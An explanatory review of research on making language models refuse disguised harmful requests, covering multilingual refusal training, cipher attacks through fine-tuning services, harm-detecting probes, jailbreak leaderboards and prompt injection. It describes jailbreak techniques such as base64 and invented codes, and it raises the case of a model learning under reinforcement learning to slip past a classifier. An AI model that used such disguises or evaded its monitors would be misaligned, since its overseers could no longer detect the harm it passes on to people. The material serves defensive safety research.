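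Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a data set of harmful requests in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, so they could measure what new training added. They used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates averaged separately over six languages with plenty of training text, such as German and Spanish, and six with less, such as Slovenian and Latvian.

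| Languages in the safety data | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| The six with more text | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training only in English removed most of the harmful answers in every group, so much of the training transfers. But the 70B model still gave harmful help in 19.8% of the Slovenian tests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. When the training data included all 12 languages, those rates were 1.5% and 0.7%.

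The 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so part of that improvement could come from the amount of data. But the amount can't explain all of it, because training on six languages used six times as many examples as English alone and still left a 5.2% success rate in the languages it omitted.

The 8B model did not follow the same pattern. English-only training left it with an average success rate of 2.5% across all 12 languages, compared with 3.5% for the full set. One possible reason is that the model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Switching to English may make refusing easier. That would be a form of transfer, though most users would not want it.

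The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, and its resistance carried over better to closely related languages. After training in Czech, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time in Polish and 6.1% in Slovak, but 16.1% in Lithuanian and 18.8% in Latvian. The direction also mattered, since attacks succeeded at most 6.2% of the time in any language after training in English, but 35% of the time in English after training in Latvian. If encodings behave similarly, training should carry over better between variants in the same family than between families, and the plain-English copies in the data set may help the model resist encoded requests more than the encoded copies help it resist plain-English ones.

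The researchers trained the models only on harmful requests and, as is common in these studies, did not test them on matched harmless ones, though they did check general knowledge and fluency. The models had also already received safety training, so the new training may have restored behavior they had learned before rather than taught it from scratch.

How far refusals transfer also depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested safety training that used only languages with plenty of text. After this training, harmful requests translated into other languages succeeded 1.2% of the time against Gemma 2 9B and 5.9% of the time against Qwen3 8B. On MultiJail, a harder multilingual set, the success rate against Qwen3 8B was 23.4%.

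Ordinary safety training may hardly transfer to languages with very little text. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Belarusian has large, close relatives such as Russian, which may explain why its rate was closer to the English one. The model may write poor Bashkir, so complying doesn't mean it gave useful help, but it evidently interpreted the requests well enough to respond without doing so well enough, or in the right way, to refuse.

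Researchers can find a "refusal direction" in a model by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes the model stop refusing. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) used prompts translated from English into 13 other languages and found that the directions were nearly parallel across languages, so the models seem to refuse through much the same internal mechanism in each. Outside English, however, they often separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly, so the mechanism may be present but fail to activate.

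### Does the model recognise the harm?

When a model helps with a harmful request in a new encoding, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and helped anyway. If it recognised the harm, training it to refuse such requests in a few encodings might be enough. If it didn't, it needs to get better at decoding the text or at connecting the decoded text to what it has learned about harm.

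Probes can help tell these cases apart, because they can detect information that the model doesn't act on. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. It scores windows of 16 tokens and averages the eight highest scores, so one alarming technical word isn't enough to trigger it. They tested it, without retraining, on text in five ciphers, including letter substitutions, rearranged letters and number codes.

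They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}})>s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

The probe would score 50% by chance. It scored 99.90% on plain text but only about 60% on the ciphers, which the model couldn't read. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers, the same probe scored up to 98.85%. The probe hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the model. Once the model could decode a message, its activations contained much the same signs of harm as they did for plain text.

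The remaining loss is larger than it looks. At an AUROC of 98.85%, the probe ranks the harmless request above the harmful one in 1.15% of pairs, compared with 0.10% on plain text. On a service with millions of harmless requests a day, that could mean many more false alarms or missed attacks.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested transfer between ciphers more systematically. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which a customer could misuse to teach the model a private cipher. To build CIFR, a benchmark for this threat, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B to answer harmful requests in different ciphers. They trained one probe on activations from several of these copies and from copies fine-tuned for innocent purposes, and held back some ciphers for testing.

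The table gives the share of harmful requests in the held-back ciphers that each monitor caught. One alternative monitor was a separate Claude model that read the text, and another was the fine-tuned model checking its own input. The researchers told both to watch for encrypted messages.

| Held-back cipher | Relation to the probe's training data | Probe | Claude | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
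| A new random alphabet | New variant | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Words hidden in lines of verse | New variant | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Letters written as grid positions | New family, according to the researchers | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The researchers summarise their result as over 99% accuracy, but the probe scored lower on the random alphabet, even though its training data included two other random alphabets. It did better on the grid cipher, the supposedly new family. This is less surprising because the grid cipher replaces each letter with a fixed code, as does a number cipher in the training data. Both are substitution ciphers under the definition of a family used here, so the result is good evidence that the probe generalises to new variants but weak evidence that it generalises to new families.

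A more serious limitation is that the benchmark has no harmless requests in cipher. The researchers measured false alarms only on models with innocent fine-tuning, whose users write in plain text, so a probe that had simply learned to flag ciphers would score just as well as one that detected harm. The same problem affects another of their findings. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers but improved sharply once its training data included a single cipher family. It may have learned to recognize harm in any cipher, or it may only have learned to recognize ciphers.

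The weak result for plain-text training also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a probe needed no retraining. Differences between the two measures may explain some of this. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas CIFR counts how many requests score above a fixed threshold. If a cipher lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC wouldn't change, but many harmful requests would fall below the threshold. The probes also differed, as He and colleagues' probe read activations from all layers throughout the text, while CIFR's read one layer at the last token.

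In both studies, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on the ciphers, so the models probably understood the encoded text better than a model would when first given a cipher. Neither study tested attackers who were trying to evade the probe.

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. But new probes on the models' later layers could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before the fine-tuning, with an AUROC above 97%. The fine-tuning had broken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, but left the information about harm largely in place.

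Tian and colleagues also found that a model can begin with a refusal and then produce harmful content. They examined 68 requests for which one fine-tuned model gave refusal openings a probability of 60% to 90%, and this happened in 52 of them. A test that looks only at the first few words of an answer would miss this problem, and training that teaches only the opening of a refusal wouldn't fix it.

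These results all came from plain text, after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, so they don't explain why a normally trained model fails on a new cipher. But they do show that a model may not refuse a request even when a probe can detect that it is harmful. The *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* experiments and o1's reasoning about past-tense requests also suggest this, since in both cases the models seemed to have more information about the danger than their answers reflected.

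If a model fails to refuse harmful requests in an encoding it wasn't trained on, a developer can use a probe to diagnose the failure. If the model can decode harmless text in that encoding, and a probe trained on plain text separates harmful from harmless requests in it, the model probably recognises the harm and needs training to act on it. If the model decodes well but the probe fails, its ability to decode may not be connected to its ability to recognise harm, and training it to write out the decoded text first seems more promising.

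### Where direct tests are missing

Sorting the results by degree shows how much of the evidence concerns monitors rather than the trained model.

| Degree | Training the model to decline | Classifiers and probes |
|---|---|---|
| New request | Andriushchenko and Flammarion cut past-tense attacks from 74% to between 0% and 24% | CIFR's probe caught every harmful request in four known ciphers |
| New variant | No direct test found; transfer between related languages is a rough parallel | CIFR's probe caught 96.8% and 99.3% |
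| New family | No direct test found for training that includes encodings; circuit breakers, trained on plain text, helped unevenly | He and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% once the model knew the cipher |
| Invented rule | No direct test found | No direct test found |

Anthropic's first classifiers belong somewhere in the middle of the last column because their result on held-out transformations doesn't separate new variants from new families.

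The lack of tests on invented rules is the most important gap, because an attacker who makes up a code can be sure the developer hasn't trained on it. CIFR's researchers left attacks that introduce a cipher during the conversation to future work. Their fine-tuned models had seen many examples of each cipher, whereas a model that learns a code from a prompt may have only a few lines of explanation.

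An invented code gives the defender one advantage because the user has to explain it in the conversation, where an exchange classifier or the model itself can read the explanation. But people also invent codes for innocent reasons, such as designing puzzles or games, so a fair test would need to include harmless conversations with invented codes.

### Exposure grows with ability

GPT-4 became vulnerable to harmful requests written in base64 because it could read them, and a model can become vulnerable in the same way to any cipher it later learns to read.

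In 2025 Maskey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models could decode only the kinds of cipher that are probably common in pretraining data. The models did badly even on Bacon's cipher, which has a simple rule but rarely appears in ordinary text. Bacon's cipher also turns a message into about eight times as many tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The researchers couldn't inspect the pretraining data, so they could only infer that performance depends on how common a cipher is there.

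Larger models tend to handle unfamiliar ciphers better. While preparing CIFR, the researchers found that the gap between a model's reasoning in plain text and in a cipher it had been taught shrank as models got larger. They also had to drop two ciphers that were more secure because the 70B model couldn't write harmful answers in them, and they expect future models to be able to use harder ones.

Fine-tuning can change a model's vulnerability to encoded requests without any new release. After fine-tuning, the model in He et al. went from being unable to read five ciphers to reading them well enough for a probe to detect harm. A developer who tests only the standard version therefore learns little about versions that customers have taught new codes.

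Encodings that a model cannot read are still worth keeping in the test set. The developer can record them as "could not decode" and run them again on each new model. If a new model can decode one of them but has a small harm gap on it, its safety training has not carried over to that encoding.

### How varied the training has to be

Training on more kinds of encoding should make transfer more likely, but it isn't obvious how many a developer needs. *ALICE* (2025) offers a rough idea for substitution ciphers. ALICE is a small neural network, with 85 million parameters, that decodes these ciphers without the key. The researchers varied only the number of different ciphers in the training data, from 10 to 10,000, and kept the number of training examples the same.

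Networks trained on few ciphers had the lowest error on their training data but failed on new ciphers, because they had memorised the ones in training. With 750 or 1,000 ciphers, accuracy on new ones rose at first, then fell and only partly recovered. With about 1,500, it was close to perfect. Since 1,500 is a tiny fraction of all possible cipher alphabets, the network must have learned a general method.

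The figure of 1,500 won't apply directly to a chat model, which starts with far more knowledge and has to judge the message as well as decode it. But the result suggests that the two substitution ciphers in the example split may be too few. A program can easily generate a new random alphabet for every training pair without enlarging the data set. It could also explain each alphabet in the prompt, which would give the developer training examples for invented rules. As with any other encoding, each alphabet should appear equally often with harmful and harmless requests.

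This variety would cover only substitution. A developer who wants the training to carry over to new families of encodings would also have to vary the kind of rule.

Developers could also train broad traits, such as honesty and concern for other people, across many subjects. A model that cares about the consequences of its answers might decline a harmful request in any encoding, even if its training never mentioned ciphers. This could help where a model recognises harm and assists anyway, but it would help much less where the model fails to recognise the harm, because these traits don't improve its ability to understand an encoded message.

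Teaching a model to decode more ciphers also gives attackers more ciphers to use. If the model learns to decode them thoroughly but only partly learns to decline harmful requests written in them, training could leave it more exposed than before. A developer can limit this risk by training mainly on encodings the model can already read or nearly read, and by checking afterward whether its decoding has improved faster than its harm gap.

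## Running a trained model together with its classifiers

Companies that host their own models usually run classifiers around them as well, so a disguised request has to get past both the model's training and the classifiers. The chance that it does is

$$P(\text{harm})=c\times m$$

where c is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model complies with, and m is the share of those same exchanges that the classifiers miss.

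How much protection a classifier adds depends on how often it misses the requests the model complies with. Suppose, for illustration, that the model complies with 20% of disguised requests and the classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, harmful help gets through 1% of the time. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the classifier. If the classifier instead misses 60% of the requests the model complies with, harmful help gets through 12% of the time.

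In that second case the classifier must miss at least 12% of all the disguised requests, because the combined figure cannot exceed the classifier's own miss rate. A developer who had measured 5% must therefore have measured it on easier requests, such as published attacks. The two layers are quite likely to miss the same requests, because developers tend to build the training data for both from the same known attacks. Sometimes, though, one layer's failure helps the other catch a request, as when a model puts a split request back together and an exchange classifier can then read it whole.

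### Where training helps most

The two rates also vary from one disguise to another. The figures in this table are again invented.

| Disguise | Model complies | Classifier misses | Harmful help gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar encoding | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| A newly invented code | 10% | 60% | 6% |

A developer who tested the model without its classifiers would start with the familiar encoding, where the model complies three times as often as it does with the invented code. Halving the compliance rate for the familiar encoding would lower the system's failures from 0.6% to 0.3%, while halving it for the invented code would lower them from 6% to 3%. An attacker who can choose between the two will use the invented code, so extra training on the familiar encoding would not stop that attacker.

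The developer should run each candidate disguise through the classifier before building the training data, and then give the most weight to disguises that the classifier misses and the model can read.

Training the model also changes the classifier's miss rate, because the requests that the model still complies with after training are probably the better-disguised ones. If training cuts compliance from 20% to 10% but the classifier's miss rate on what remains rises from 5% to 8%, failures fall from 1% to 0.8%, rather than to the 0.5% expected if the miss rate had stayed the same. The developer therefore has to measure the miss rate again after each training run.

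A model and classifier together can reject more harmless requests than either would alone, because either one can block a request. If the model wrongly refuses 10% of harmless encoded requests and the classifier independently blocks 5%, the system rejects 14.5% of them. The developer therefore needs to measure the harm gap of the whole system as well as the model's own.

### FAR.AI's tests of whole systems

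FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, compared four hosted systems in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest modify the attack, and 17 of them transform the text, for example with base64, ROT13 or look-alike letters. The researchers used at most one transformation per attack because models often couldn't read text that had been transformed more than once.

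They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The test set contained 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each attack went through three stages:

1. The researchers tried it on eight requests in a domain, and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried it on 24 other requests, again requiring success on half.
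3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
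| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $24 in the cheapest case, cyber requests to Grok. The two low averages are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, taking into account that many of the jailbreaks were close variants of one another. By that method, a universal jailbreak in a single domain other than biology cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Whether Gemini's cost was under $300 therefore depends on the calculation, but the ranking of the systems is the same under both.

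The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about three in 1,000 such attacks could still be universal jailbreaks, and finding one at that rate would cost roughly $14,200. If a larger search had also failed, the bound would have been higher even though the systems were the same.

The grading looks accurate enough for this comparison. In a check of 600 responses, the automatic graders marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed attacks are less of a concern for the other two developers, because people who read 200 responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful attacks.

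However, the toolkit did not include attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which were far more effective than fixed attacks in earlier tests. The researchers also didn't test harmless requests in the same disguises, so a system could have done well partly by blocking anything unusual.

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a system must prevent every known or easily found version of these fixed attacks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. If a system fails, an attacker can break it with methods that other companies already defend against, but passing doesn't certify that it is secure.

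Timm and colleagues recommend several layers for reaching the standard, including filters that can read base64 and ROT13, monitors on the model's activations, and training in the style of deliberative alignment. They also recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, especially when the visible answer is encoded. This monitoring complements training a model to decode a request before judging it. If the model writes out the decoded request in its reasoning, the classifier can read it in plain language, so the training can reduce how often the classifier misses harmful requests as well as how often the model complies with them.

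### Results since July

The developers of the two strongest systems had improved them over more than a year. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the organization found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that testers could still jailbreak every frontier system, though for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. More capable models were hardly any harder to break (R² = 0.097), which suggests that the improvement came from work on the safeguards.

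Other rankings partly agree with FAR.AI's. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own index. Grok 4.7 High is third in a later F5 table, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so the July result may not describe newer Grok models.

Gray Swan, another security company, measures the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help. For models released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these rates:

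| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even at 1.4%, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because succeeding once on one request is much easier than finding a method that works on three quarters of a domain. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all first refused the testers, then gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. A system with no known universal jailbreak can evidently still fail on particular requests.

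### Why these tests can't isolate the model's training

A test of the whole system measures the share of harmful requests the model complies with, multiplied by the share of those the classifier misses. If harmful help gets through 1% of the time, the model might comply with 20% of harmful requests while the classifier misses 5% of those, or the model might comply with 2% while the classifier misses half. Without the classifier, the first model would give harmful help ten times as often as the second.

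In one respect, FAR.AI's data come close to separating the effect of the classifiers from that of the model. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service rejected plain harmful requests before the model began to answer. The ranges cover their two sets of requests.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81–83% | 97–100% | 100% | 81–100% |
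| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 81–94% |
| Chemical | 39% | 0–3% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | 0% | 100% | 3–20% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6–11% |

Google and SpaceXAI blocked requests most heavily in biology, the only domain where the random attacks found no universal jailbreak against their systems. This suggests that filters on incoming prompts were much of the reason. But GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked almost no plain chemical requests in advance, and the attacks also found no universal jailbreak against it in chemistry. Either the model itself declined or a monitor acted after it had started to answer, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Claude Fable 5 never got to answer any of the plain requests, so the results don't show how it would have responded.

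To measure what training adds, a developer would test the model from before and after the training, each with classifiers on and off. The developer would give all four versions the same harmful and harmless requests and log which layer stopped each one. Comparing the models with classifiers off shows how much the training improved the model, while comparing them with classifiers on shows how much of that improvement users of the hosted service would notice. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model unless the developer gives them access without the classifiers.

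### What developers report about the model itself

Anthropic's paired releases of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos come close to such a comparison. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions again share one underlying model, and only approved organisations can use Mythos.

For the September versions, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, the configuration with looser safeguards, and described the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. These tests reflect the model's own behaviour more than tests of Fable would, but they don't show how it behaves without safeguards, because Mythos still has some. In the same system card, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a claim about the model and its safeguards together.

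paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about that system card, points out a further complication. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 ran on the older model that answers flagged requests. The refusal training of the older model is therefore a layer of its own. Suppose, as an illustration, that the classifier flags 95% of disguised requests and the older model complies with 3% of those. Then 2.85% of all the requests get harmful help from the older model, nearly three times the 1% that gets through in the first calculation above. The help comes from a less capable model, which is the reason for the switch, but a developer who trains only the newest model against disguise leaves this route open.

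paddo also reports a direct comparison of the two configurations on ordinary work. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done through a computer's command line, because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Publishing attack success rates for both configurations in the same way would show how much of Fable's resistance depends on the extra safeguards.

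### Training against prompt injection

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user. A web page might contain a line telling the model to forward the user's emails. Training usually teaches the model to give instructions from the developer and the user priority over anything in a document or a tool's output. In a training example, the model summarises the page as the user asked and ignores the planted line.

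This training is relevant because developers apply it to models in daily use. Judging by the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports on prompt injection separately from its other safeguards. Gray Swan also has a separate benchmark for it. But good results on prompt injection wouldn't necessarily carry over to disguised requests, since the model has to make a different kind of decision.

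A model can resist prompt injection by checking where an instruction came from. An instruction inside a web page has no authority, whether it is in English or base64, so the model doesn't need to judge whether it is harmful. This helps because an injected instruction may ask for something that is usually harmless, such as forwarding an email. A disguised harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so the model can't reject it based on its origin and has to judge what it asks for.

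The right response also differs, because a model that finds a planted instruction should carry on with the user's task. Refusing the whole task would let the attacker disrupt the user's work. Both kinds of training teach the model that it doesn't have to follow a message just because it has decoded it, so encoded instructions planted in documents could be useful extra training examples. The harmless half would need to include documents whose instructions the user has asked the model to follow, such as an installation guide. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore every instruction it finds in a file.

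### Classifier verdicts as a training signal

A classifier that already reads every exchange can also help train the model. It can score far more answers than people could label. The developer could use its scores to choose examples for refusal training, or reward the model during reinforcement learning for answers the classifier passes.

The drawback is that the classifier can only label harm it recognises. The table continues the first example, in which the model complies with 20% of disguised requests and the classifier misses 5% of those. All the figures are invented.

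| | Model complies and the classifier flags it | Model complies and the classifier misses it | Classifier's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| Training removes most of what the classifier flags | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| The model learns to avoid the classifier | 1% | 3% | 75% |

In the second row, training has cut the model's compliance from 20% to 2%, but the same amount of harmful help reaches users because the classifier was already blocking the answers that training removed. The training would still help anyone who ran the model without the classifier. In the last row, training has rewarded the model for wording harmful answers in a way the classifier doesn't recognise. The amount of harmful help reaching users has tripled, but a developer who counted only flagged answers would report a fall from 19% to 1%.

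A reward based on the classifier's verdict is the same whether the model avoids harm or only avoids detection, so reinforcement learning will strengthen whichever the model happens to try successfully. If the classifier is a linear probe, training can also change the activations it reads so that the probe no longer responds. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks at a July conference, lists "probes a model learns to slip" among the weaknesses of current safety measurements.

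Using the classifier to choose training examples is safer than using it as the reward. For encoded requests, the developer also has a better source of labels than any classifier. The developer encoded the requests and kept the plain copies, which show whether a request is harmful even when the classifier misses the encoded version. If the classifier's output is part of the reward, the developer should check the result with another detector that was never used in training, and have people read a sample of the answers that the classifier passed.

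### When a new disguise appears

The classifier is the quickest part of the system to change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to paddo, the model's weights had not changed, but the classifier was passing hard, harmless tasks to an older model, which led some users to think Fable 5 had become less capable.

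Anthropic could also loosen its filters quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology.

A developer first has to hear about a new disguise. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that companies decide for themselves when to act on a report. (Gleave leads FAR.AI, which submits such reports.) The developer then has to decide which reports are urgent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*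 (Ferreira, 2026), the rating takes account of how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

What to do next depends on why the disguise worked.

| Why it worked | Change to the classifier at once | Addition to the next training run |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier can read the disguise but had no examples of it | Add harmful and harmless examples and retrain | A modest number of matched pairs |
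| The classifier can't read it | Send such text to a larger classifier, or block it on the most dangerous subjects | Many matched pairs, in several variants |
| Only the answer is disguised | Check the answer together with the prompt and the model's reasoning | Examples that answer in plain language |

Most of the training effort should go to the middle row, because its emergency measure burdens users the most. Once the new model can decode that text and judge it, and a harm gap confirms this, the developer can lift the block. The developer should again keep one variant out of the training data for testing.

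Changes to the classifier do not restrain an attacker who has the model's weights. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a new index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For this reason, it tests open-weight models without classifiers and closed models through their developers' services. The comparison is fair from an attacker's point of view, but it compares a model alone with a whole system. That probably contributes to results like Davies' estimate that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) likewise reports that open-weight models did worst in a test of models working as agents.

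After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can repair it only by training a new version, which protects only the people who switch to it. An attacker can keep the old weights or fine-tune the new ones until the model stops refusing. The developer therefore has to test the model against disguises before release, including encodings that the model can barely read but could learn through later fine-tuning.
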